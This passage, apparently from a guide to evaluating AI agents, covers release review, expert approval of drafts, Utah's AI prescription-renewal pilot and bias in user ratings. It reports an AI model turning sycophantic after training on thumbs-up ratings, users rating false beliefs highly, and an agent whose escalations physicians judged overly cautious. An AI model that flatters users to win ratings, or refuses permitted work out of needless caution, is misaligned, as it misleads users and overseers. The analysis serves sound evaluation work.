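The company's review had most of the stages a careful team would want: offline tests, safety tests, a small live A/B test, and time for experienced staff to talk to the model. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

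None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between its favourable results and the testers' impressions. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

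OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its rules for approving releases. Its safety tests could already block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company said it would also treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let users who wanted to give direct feedback try some updates early.

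The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its A/B tests measure those same ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they use the model. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on these tests, whether or not its answers were good for them. Similarly, customers would give excellent ratings to a refund agent that paid every claim, even the invalid ones.

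### When an expert's objection should stop a release

This case alone doesn't show that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. People remember it because the launch went badly, and OpenAI gives no count of earlier updates that felt slightly off to some testers and turned out fine. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that odd-feeling models are common in AI development and that identifying what is wrong with them can be very hard. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and thinks researchers are strongly inclined to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

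It is difficult to decide whether testers' unease should block a release. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 candidate versions have a serious fault that the tests miss, and that testers feel uneasy about 3 of those 5 and 14 of the 95 sound versions. If the team blocked every version that made testers uneasy, only 3 of the 17 blocked versions, or about 18%, would be faulty. This could still be a sensible policy if a bad release did at least five times as much harm as holding back a good one. That might well be true for a model with hundreds of millions of users, but probably not for an internal tool that the team can restore in a minute.

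A tester's objection to a release deserves more weight when it concerns something the tests don't measure. Good scores in mathematics or coding, for example, would not show that GPT-4o wasn't flattering people. But if a tester says that the refund agent has become slower, and the logs show that it hasn't, the team should normally rely on the logs. An objection is also more convincing when several testers raise it independently, or when the good test results come from the same kind of data that trained the model.

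Vetoing too many releases also does harm. Suppose the new refund agent would reduce wrong replies from 5% to 4%. At 1,000 conversations a day, each week of delay means about 70 more customers get wrong replies. Delayed changes also tend to pile up into larger releases, which makes the cause of a problem harder to find. If testers can stop a release without giving a reason, the agent may come to reflect their taste more than customers' needs.

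When a tester objects to a new version, a short delay to investigate would often be better than ignoring the objection or blocking the release indefinitely. The tester picks out conversations that seem wrong and describes the problem as well as possible. Other experts then compare old and new replies to similar requests without knowing which is which. If they judge the new reply worse in 15 of 20 pairs, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.04. At ten minutes a pair, one expert can review all 20 in less than three and a half hours. The comparison can't prove that the difference matters to users, but it turns a vague impression into something the team can discuss and later test for.

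The comparison may also find nothing, because 20 pairs can easily miss a fault that appears in only a few conversations. If the possible harm is serious, the team could still hold the version back or try it on a few customers while experts read every reply. Otherwise, it seems reasonable to let the objection lapse after a fixed time. Recording objections and what happened afterwards would help the team learn whose objections tend to be justified, though it will never learn what would have happened with versions it didn't release.

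### Releasing changes on automated results alone

Some companies release certain changes on automated results alone, without human approval. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already did this and 24% were working towards doing so within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

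The August survey had 140 respondents. Plumb reports that 16% of them had no autonomous agents, so the 56% figure is based on about 118 answers. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a briefing on the results by the consultancy Renascence. If the same proportion had agents, the 75% figure would be based on about 91 answers. For random samples of these sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the fall from 75% to 56% would be about 6 to 32 points.

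Each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the samples were not random and the figures don't track the same companies over time. Final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 44% of July's respondents and 53% of August's. Plumb found that the share willing to do without human review fell among these decision-makers as well, from 88% to 61%. They were more willing than other respondents in both months, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure slightly and doesn't explain the fall. The two samples may have differed in other ways.

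An earlier survey, reported in June in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, can't be added directly to the series because its 66% is a share of all 157 respondents, including any without autonomous agents. Out of all respondents, the August figure is 47%.

In August, 61% of survey respondents whose companies test before release said that, at least once in the previous year, an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. A company with one such failure in 50 releases counts the same as a company with many, so 61% is not the share of releases that went wrong.

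For the refund agent, the team might let automated checks approve a new greeting if code confirms that the agent made the same decisions and payments as before on every stored request. A change to how the agent recognises a faulty item should still go to the specialist, because the expected decisions may need to be reviewed again.

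## Expert approval of individual responses before they are sent

When a wrong reply could do serious harm, a company can have a qualified person approve every reply before it goes out. For the refund agent, a support specialist checks each draft against the customer's message, the order and the returns policy, then sends, edits or rejects it.

If the specialist notices that the draft about the headphones uses the wrong rule, the customer gets a refund and the team gets a labelled failure with a corrected answer. The specialist's other choices also leave a record, but they say less about the draft:

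| Specialist's action | What the customer gets | Evidence about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it unchanged | The draft, with any error the specialist missed | The specialist saw nothing that had to change |
| Edits it | The specialist's version | Something could be better, perhaps only the tone |
| Rejects it | A new reply | The draft was unsuitable, for a reason the specialist has to record |
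| Never uses it | Possibly no reply at all | Almost none |

A team that counts every expert edit as a failure will mix up wrong decisions with clumsy wording. For refunds, code can separate the two by comparing the decision in the draft with the decision in the sent reply.

Unused drafts can be even more misleading. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts. The system had written a draft for every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Counting all unused drafts as rejections would have included thousands that nobody had judged.

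### Whether reviewers catch errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians correct AI drafts. They gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Some errors were false statements and others were omissions that could harm the patient. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

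According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, which corresponds to seven to nine of the 20 physicians. Between 13 and 15 failed to deal with the errors adequately, so several must have edited a flawed draft without correcting the error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

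The simulation was small, and the physicians were not treating real patients. All of them worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed, though, and reviewers who see an error only once in 100 drafts might well become less attentive.

Expert review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be easier to catch because a garbled word often looks wrong. According to the same paper, omissions are particularly hard to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. The headphones refusal has this problem too, because it leaves out the rule for faulty goods.

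*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the system's drafts in live pilots, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they could be sent. This shows that clinicians are selective, but not that they catch the errors in the drafts they use.

### What an unedited approval is worth

Suppose the refund agent writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong. The specialists leave every correct draft alone and fix a third of the wrong ones, roughly the rate in the simulation. They correct 17 drafts and miss 33, so 3.4% of the 983 drafts sent unchanged are wrong. From the 17 recorded corrections, the team could easily conclude that the agent is wrong 1.7% of the time instead of 5%.

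Now suppose a specialist decides each case from the customer's message, the order and the policy, without seeing the draft. The only choice is whether to refund, and the specialist gets it right 90% of the time. If the specialist and the agent make their mistakes independently, they agree on 86% of cases:

(0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.86

The agent and the specialist are both wrong in 0.5% of all cases, which is about 0.6% of the cases where they agree. An independent answer that matches the draft is therefore much better evidence than an approval, even though this specialist is wrong one time in ten. The advantage shrinks if the agent and the specialist misunderstand the policy in the same way.

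It takes longer for specialists to write their own answer before seeing the AI's draft, so a team could ask for this on a random 5% of drafts. The specialist then reads the draft and sends whichever reply is better. Where staff already answer without AI, a team can compare AI drafts with their past replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real responses in a dataset built with health professionals. The researchers used it in a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians.

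The team could also measure how often its specialists miss errors by adding known bad drafts to their queue, with a block that stops them from reaching customers. If specialists catch 12 of 40, their catch rate is 30%, and 17 corrections in ordinary work suggest about 57 real errors:

estimated errors = corrections / catch rate = 17 / 0.30 ≈ 57

With only 40 planted drafts, the total could be anywhere from about 40 to 110 because of uncertainty in the catch rate alone. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, so old failures such as the headphones refusal work better than invented mistakes. Specialists should know that the team plants errors, or they may see it as a trap.

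### Physician review of a diagnostic agent

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested draft-and-approve review on a harder task in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their agent, a version of Google's medical system AMIE, questions a patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second agent checks each message and removes any such advice. When the first agent has enough information, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary-care physician later reads the note and the draft, edits them if necessary, and approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

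The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, two groups did the agent's job under the same restrictions, one made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of less experienced physicians. Experienced physicians reviewed everyone's work. Independent physicians, who did not know which group had handled a case, rated the results. The agent did better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans, and the final decisions after physician review were also better in its cases. Reviewing the agent's work took less time than physicians had needed for whole consultations in earlier research.

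Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally take a history while forbidden to give advice. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the less experienced physicians on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of interview. Better drafts would also improve the final decisions, so better decisions don't show that the reviewing physicians caught the agent's errors. The paper's illustration of the review screen shows the agent's note from one of the simulated consultations, which omits that the patient might need hospital care.

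The screen does help reviewers somewhat with such gaps. It shows the full conversation beside the note, so a physician can check what the patient said. If the agent has failed to ask an important question, the physician can choose the follow-up option. Similarly, a refund specialist who could only send, edit or reject a response might guess what is wrong with the headphones, and a button for asking the customer would make guessing less tempting.

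### Sending doubtful drafts to an expert

Specialists who have to rush through all of a day's 1,000 refund drafts will miss more errors, so the team may prefer to have them review fewer drafts more carefully.

In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team that used an automated judge also used human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. One team, labeled C01, has an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifying risks. At another, labeled C15, experts validate configurations for incidents in live systems.

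Suppose the refund team's judge has high confidence in 800 of the day's 1,000 drafts. Specialists read the other 200 and a random 40 (5%) of the 800. If 2% of the high-confidence drafts are wrong, specialists who read carefully will find about one error a day among the 40. After 20 days they will have read 800 high-confidence drafts, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1 percentage point.

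The shop then shortens the period for returning faulty goods from twelve months to six, but nobody updates the agent or the judge. Both confidently apply the old rule, so wrong drafts among the 800 rise to 10%, or 80 a day. The random check now finds about four errors a day instead of one. Without this check, specialists would keep reading the doubtful drafts, which look much as they did before, and might not learn of the problem until the finance department noticed the extra refunds.

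Dropping the random share would be riskier for C01. Its other feedback comes late, so a high-confidence mistake could recur many times before anyone traced it to the agent. At C15, a wrong configuration that the judge accepted might go unnoticed until an incident.

The team also needs the random share to decide how high the judge's confidence must be for it to clear a draft. If specialists find almost no errors among the high-confidence drafts, the team can let the judge clear more of them. If they find many, the team should send more drafts to the specialists. Hiding the judge's score during these checks helps, since a specialist who sees a high score may read less carefully.

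But the random check directly protects very few customers, because it can stop only about one in 20 of the judge's confident errors before the replies go out. If a type of reply would be seriously harmful when wrong, such as a refusal to a customer who reports that a charger caught fire, the team should send every draft of that type to a person, whatever the judge's confidence.

### Relaxing review in Utah

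Utah has published a plan for reducing expert approval in stages. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI agent to renew prescriptions there, under a state programme that temporarily waives some rules. The agent asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new treatment or handle controlled substances.

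The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

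Some press reports conflict with the signed agreement on how much physicians must review. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that Doctronic required physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sets the number at 250 patients across all drugs, as does Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that phase two will check only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires review of every case in that phase.

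Moving from phase one to phase two removes much of the protection but keeps the physicians' labels. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal, but in phase two the pharmacy may already have dispensed the medicine when the physician finds the mistake. By phase three, most renewals get no physician review, although the agent must still pass complex cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can request a review.

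Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommendations. The agent did not renew the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations and considered the rest overly cautious.

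The 97% agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because the second review could raise it but not lower it. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician questioned nine, and the second physician cleared about six of those. Nobody reports a second review of the 91 that the first physician approved. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

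The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This comparison is useful, but physicians who see a recommendation first may lean towards accepting it. A stronger test would include a sample of cases that physicians decided without seeing the recommendation. The state also removed one drug from the permitted list.

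About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. The office thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason applies only to phase one, but the board was worried about the agent authorising renewals without enough clinical oversight. The officials did say that Doctronic must show consistent safety before each further phase. The agreement lists physician agreement among its benchmarks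 but sets no required figure for it.

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated prescription renewals soon (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one about seven months after it began. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. By then Utah had added three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

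### What 250 patients can show

A first batch of 250 patients is large enough to expose common faults. If the agent made a certain mistake with one patient in 50, the batch would almost certainly include it. If the mistake affected one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it in the batch would be only 22%, rising to 71% over the 1,250 patients in phases one and two.

Suppose physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the agent recommended renewal for only 72% of those patients, the rule applies to about 180 of them, and the bound rises to 1.7%. The bound also rises if physicians miss errors. If they noticed only a third of dangerous renewals, as in the patient-message simulation, it would be 3.6% for 250 renewals. Physicians may well be better at checking prescriptions than messages, but the pilot's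 agreement rates can't show that.

The batch also provides little evidence about any particular medicine. Fierce Healthcare reports 191 permitted drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average fewer than two cases per drug. The agreement's drug list has at least nine broad classes, such as cardiovascular and metabolic medicines. If the patients were split evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and a clean result would leave an upper bound of about 10% for that class. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class, as Axios described, would lower this bound to 1.2% but require about 2,250 reviews.

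The physicians can't catch some errors no matter how many renewals they read. They judge each renewal from the information the agent gathered, so they may not notice that a patient forgot to mention a new medicine. They also review it before the patient takes the first pill, so they can't see a side effect that develops weeks later. Finding these errors requires follow-up with patients and reports from their own doctors.

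Monthly sampling in phase three would be slow to find a new fault. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and a fault affects five of them. A 5% sample has a 23% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 10% sample has a 41% chance. The company could sample renewals involving blood thinners at a higher rate, because mistakes with them can be especially dangerous, as long as it still reviewed some renewals of every kind.

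Changes to the agent can also make the early results outdated. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines where physicians had found it overly cautious. It would then approve renewals that it used to pass to a physician, and these are probably harder than the cases it approved before. The physicians' 91% agreement doesn't cover them, so it would be safer to return to full review for those cases, even if the rest of the pilot no longer required it.

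## What user reactions in production show and miss

Once the refund agent is live, customers react to its replies, and collecting those reactions takes no expert time. But a reaction shows only what the customer thought of a reply or did next. A customer who believes a wrong answer may react as if it were right.

### Types of signal

| Signal | What it measures | Failures that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
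| Thumbs up or down | Whether a customer who chose to vote liked the reply | Errors that customers believed or didn't bother to rate |
| Written complaint | Problems serious enough to write about | Small errors and unnoticed ones |
| Edit to a draft | What the person using the draft wanted to change | Errors the person overlooked |
| Acceptance of an offer or draft | Whether the person went ahead | Wrong advice that the person followed |
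| Rephrased question | Whether the first reply met the request | Customers who believed the reply or gave up |
| Request for a human | Lost patience, or a preference for people | Customers who believed the reply or left |
| Later outcome, such as a reopened ticket | Whether the problem came back | Customers who never return |

Anthropic describes explicit feedback, such as ratings and bug reports, as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain what went wrong. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied.

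Implicit signals, such as rephrased questions, cover more conversations but are harder to interpret. A customer who says nothing after a reply may have solved the problem or given up. A reopened ticket is better evidence that the problem remains, but it comes late. The number of reopened tickets also depends on how easy it is to reopen one.

A single message can contain several signals. If a customer writes "Thanks, that's clear, but the refund went to my old card", a program that assigns one label may record only the thanks. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that feedback in conversation logs is often composite and noisy, and that datasets built from it generally keep one signal per message or an overall score. Storing the customer's words along with the label is safer.

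Errors in the customer's favour are especially hard to find from user reactions. If the agent refunds $80 for an unwanted coat returned on day 45, the customer has no reason to complain, ask for a person or reopen the ticket. The shop will find the mistake only by checking the refund against its policy.

### Wrong answers that users believe

The owner of the faulty headphones may also leave no negative signal. The agent refused politely and cited a real 30-day rule, so the customer might thank it, give it a thumbs up and buy another pair.

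*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

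When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that information, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, which was not a reliable difference. The models had instructions to persuade, which a refund agent normally doesn't. The questions were also hard, with two possible answers and an average score of 47% in a preliminary test. But a customer who has never read the returns policy finds the agent's answer just as hard to judge.

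Several other studies had similar findings. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 despite flaws in the results. They rarely checked the charts and tended to react only when something was visibly wrong.

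Even users who notice something odd may keep quiet. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a few participants didn't challenge a chatbot's manipulative behaviour because they doubted their own judgement or assumed such systems work that way.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show the same problem in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Those in which users had acted on its advice and showed signs of regret received a much lower share. Ratings can catch an error that the user discovers before voting, but many people who regret following advice will never return to rate the conversation.

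A team can measure how many failures its user signals miss by checking them against expert labels. Suppose experts read 200 random refund conversations and find 20 wrong replies, and only 6 of the 20 customers who received them voted the reply down, complained, rephrased the question, asked for a person or reopened the ticket. The signals would have caught 30% of the failures. This estimate is rough because there are so few failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%.

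### Why the share of thumbs-up misleads

Most customers don't vote, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations and gives a bad answer in 10% of them. Suppose also that 5% of the customers who get a bad answer vote down, 1% of those who get a good answer vote up, and nobody else votes.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
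| Customers who vote | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Votes | 90 up | 50 down | 140 |

Only 90 of the 140 votes (64%) are thumbs-up, although 90% of the answers were good. This is selection bias, because the chance that a conversation receives a vote depends on the quality the team is trying to measure. Collecting more votes won't remove the bias, since the share would still be 64% with a million conversations and the same voting habits.

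If q is the share of good answers, u the share of satisfied customers who vote up, and d the share of dissatisfied customers who vote down, then:

share of thumbs-up = q × u / (q × u + (1 − q) × d)

Doubling both voting rates doesn't change the result, which depends only on the ratio of d to u. The bias can also go the other way. If 5% of satisfied customers and 1% of dissatisfied ones voted, 98% of the votes for the same agent would be thumbs-up.

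### When voting habits change

Suppose the shop starts asking for a rating after each successful conversation, and the share of satisfied customers who vote up rises from 1% to 3%. Thumbs-up then rise from 64% to 84% of all votes, although the agent hasn't changed.

The new prompt could even hide a serious decline. If the share of bad answers doubled to 20% at the same time, there would be 240 votes up and 100 down. The thumbs-up share on the dashboard would still rise from the original 64% to 71%.

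One kind of complaint can also become a larger share of the total without becoming more common. Suppose that 40 of the 50 thumbs-down concern broken tracking links and 10 concern wrong refusals. If engineers repair most of the links and complaints about them fall to 10, wrong refusals rise from a fifth of complaints to half, even though no more customers are receiving them. Counting complaints per 10,000 conversations avoids mistaking this for an increase in wrong refusals, though the count still depends on how readily people complain.

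*Who's in Charge?* tracked Claude's rated conversations over about a year. Conversations in which the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Possible explanations included a change in which users gave feedback, and better models reducing complaints about basic failures, so that other problems made up more of the sample. The data could not show which explanations were right.

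An A/B test with the same rating button for both versions avoids some of these problems, but a more agreeable version may still get higher ratings without being more accurate, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update probably did.

### Estimating quality from votes

Rearranging the formula gives the share of good answers from the vote counts:

q / (1 − q) = (d / u) × (votes up / votes down)

With d/u = 5, the right-hand side is 5 × 90/50 = 9, so q is 90%. But the team doesn't know d/u. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) takes dissatisfied users to be typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones. Across that range, the refund agent's 140 votes could mean that 73% to 92% of its answers were good.

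More elaborate statistics can't get round this. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, point out that the votes on any topic provide two numbers, the total and how many are positive, while the team has three unknowns: quality and the two voting rates. They therefore add loose assumptions about how people vote. They tested the method on a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users casting the votes:

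| Estimate | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True value | 62% |
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% |
| Votes reweighted by topic | 36% |
| With assumptions about voting | 55% (95% interval 38% to 72%) |

In 50 further simulations, the interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide, too wide to help with most release decisions. Real voters might also fit the method's assumptions less well than the simulated ones did, because the method assumed that about 7% of satisfied users vote, which is the middle of the range from which the simulation drew its basic voting rates.

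Morandi and Viswanathan also offer a shortcut for estimating d/u from a dashboard. It assumes that half of all answers are good. For the refund agent, it gives 50/90, or about 0.56, but the true ratio is 5. Putting 0.56 into the formula returns the 50% the shortcut assumed. They consider the shortcut safe for systems with 30% to 70% good answers, so it doesn't suit a team with a good agent.

They also recommend comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have labelled. The refund team can also use such labels to calibrate the votes. If experts read a random sample and find that 90% of answers are good, the month's votes imply that d/u is 5. If the next month has 80 upvotes and 100 downvotes, the formula gives 5 × 80/100 = 4. The estimate then falls to 80%, which gives the team good reason to order another expert review.

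This calibration holds only while users' voting habits stay the same. Morandi and Viswanathan expect voting rates to carry over to new versions of a system as long as the rating buttons don't change. That seems optimistic if a new version's mistakes are harder to notice.

Their simulation also assumes that every vote correctly reflects whether the answer was good. Suppose half of the refund agent's 1,000 bad answers convince customers, who then vote like satisfied ones. The agent would get 95 votes up and 25 down, and the formula with d/u = 5 would estimate that 95% of its answers were good. That is the correct share of satisfied customers, but only 90% of all customers got a good answer.

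### The dispute over feedback in conversations

Customers also give feedback in the conversation itself, for example by writing "They're broken, I haven't changed my mind." Researchers disagree about how much a developer can gain from such messages.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied real conversations from WildChat, where people used GPT models for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where people mostly tried out and compared models. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that over half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, corrected it or asked for clarification. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of this feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was a poor guide to quality because users in LMSYS often praised a model for complying with a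 harmful request.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each reply that had drawn negative feedback, one from the user's original request alone and one from the request and the feedback. A reward model, which scores responses, compared the two. On LMSYS, it preferred the version written with feedback in 48% of pairs when given the feedback, but in only 19% when given just the original request.

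Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the replacements. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. With WildChat data, using the feedback raised the models' scores from 6.38 to 6.86 and from 5.77 to 6.32. With LMSYS data, one model improved slightly and the other didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, using the feedback lowered the score in all four comparisons. They suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

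Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that faulty evaluation had hidden the value of feedback. Using 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations, they had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise each criticised response with and without the feedback. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and assessed whether each revision had resolved the issue.

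The judge then compared each pair of revisions, this time without seeing the feedback. In the decisive cases, only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue, so the judge should have preferred it:

| Real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Issues resolved with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Number of decisive cases | 215 | 274 |
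| Judge preferred the corrected response | 34% | 54% |
| Judge preferred the uncorrected response | 63% | 41% |

The measure of resolution behind these results is weak. When people checked 63 of the real cases, their agreement with the measure had a kappa of only 0.24. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also call it an approximation, because a revision can do what the user asked and still be wrong.

This makes the large model's 34% hard to interpret. The judge preferred that model's revision with feedback almost as often, 32.5% of the time, across all 1,000 real cases, including those where both revisions or neither had resolved the issue. The judge may have missed real corrections, or many of the supposed corrections may not have been real. For the small model, limiting the comparison to decisive cases raised the share from 35% to 54%, so the measure probably did identify some real corrections there.

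Don-Yehiya and colleagues got firmer evidence from a second experiment. They planted errors, such as a missing step or a reversed condition, in good answers to 500 hard questions and wrote simulated feedback that explained each fix. Because they knew what each error was, agreement with human checks was much better (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised resolution from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 49% to 81% for the small one. In the decisive cases, the judge preferred the corrected response 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

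The same judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy with a planted error, so it could usually spot the error when nothing else differed. Separate revisions also differ in style, and those made without feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones. Judges also did worse on problems that a similarly capable model had failed to fix without help.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that an automated comparison often favours the response written without feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used planted errors to show that feedback helps a model repair the response the user criticised. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. Liu and colleagues trained models and found that the benefit did not transfer reliably to other people's requests.

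The refund team can most safely use a customer's correction to repair the case it came from. Suppose the agent's first revision offers a refund for the faulty headphones and its second refuses one in a warmer tone. A judge without the customer's correction or the policy could easily choose the refusal. The team should give the judge both and have a specialist read the cases where the two revisions reach different decisions.

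### Personal wishes and general corrections

Some feedback applies only to the person who gives it. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but making every pasta recipe vegan would serve other users badly.

Gemini 3 Flash read each conversation and classified the feedback as general if it would improve the response for another user with the same question. Feedback about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essential information counted as general, but feedback about matters of taste or one user's situation did not. The model classified 47.9% of the negative feedback as general. A person checked 165 of its classifications, confirmed 86.1%, rejected 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

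That share comes from open conversations on all sorts of subjects, so a support team should expect a different one. For the refund agent, the same test might sort feedback like this:

| Customer's message | Type | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty items have 12 months, not 30 days" | General, if true | Check the policy and correct the expected answer |
| "I'd rather have store credit" | Personal | Meet the request in this conversation |
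| "I meant the other pair I ordered" | Personal | Check whether the agent should have asked which pair |
| "Keep it shorter" | Personal | Count how many customers ask for this |

Personal feedback is still useful. If hundreds of customers ask for shorter replies, the team may change the default. If many have to explain which order they meant, the agent should probably ask before it looks anything up. A filter that deletes every personal message would hide both patterns.

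### Why experts should check feedback first

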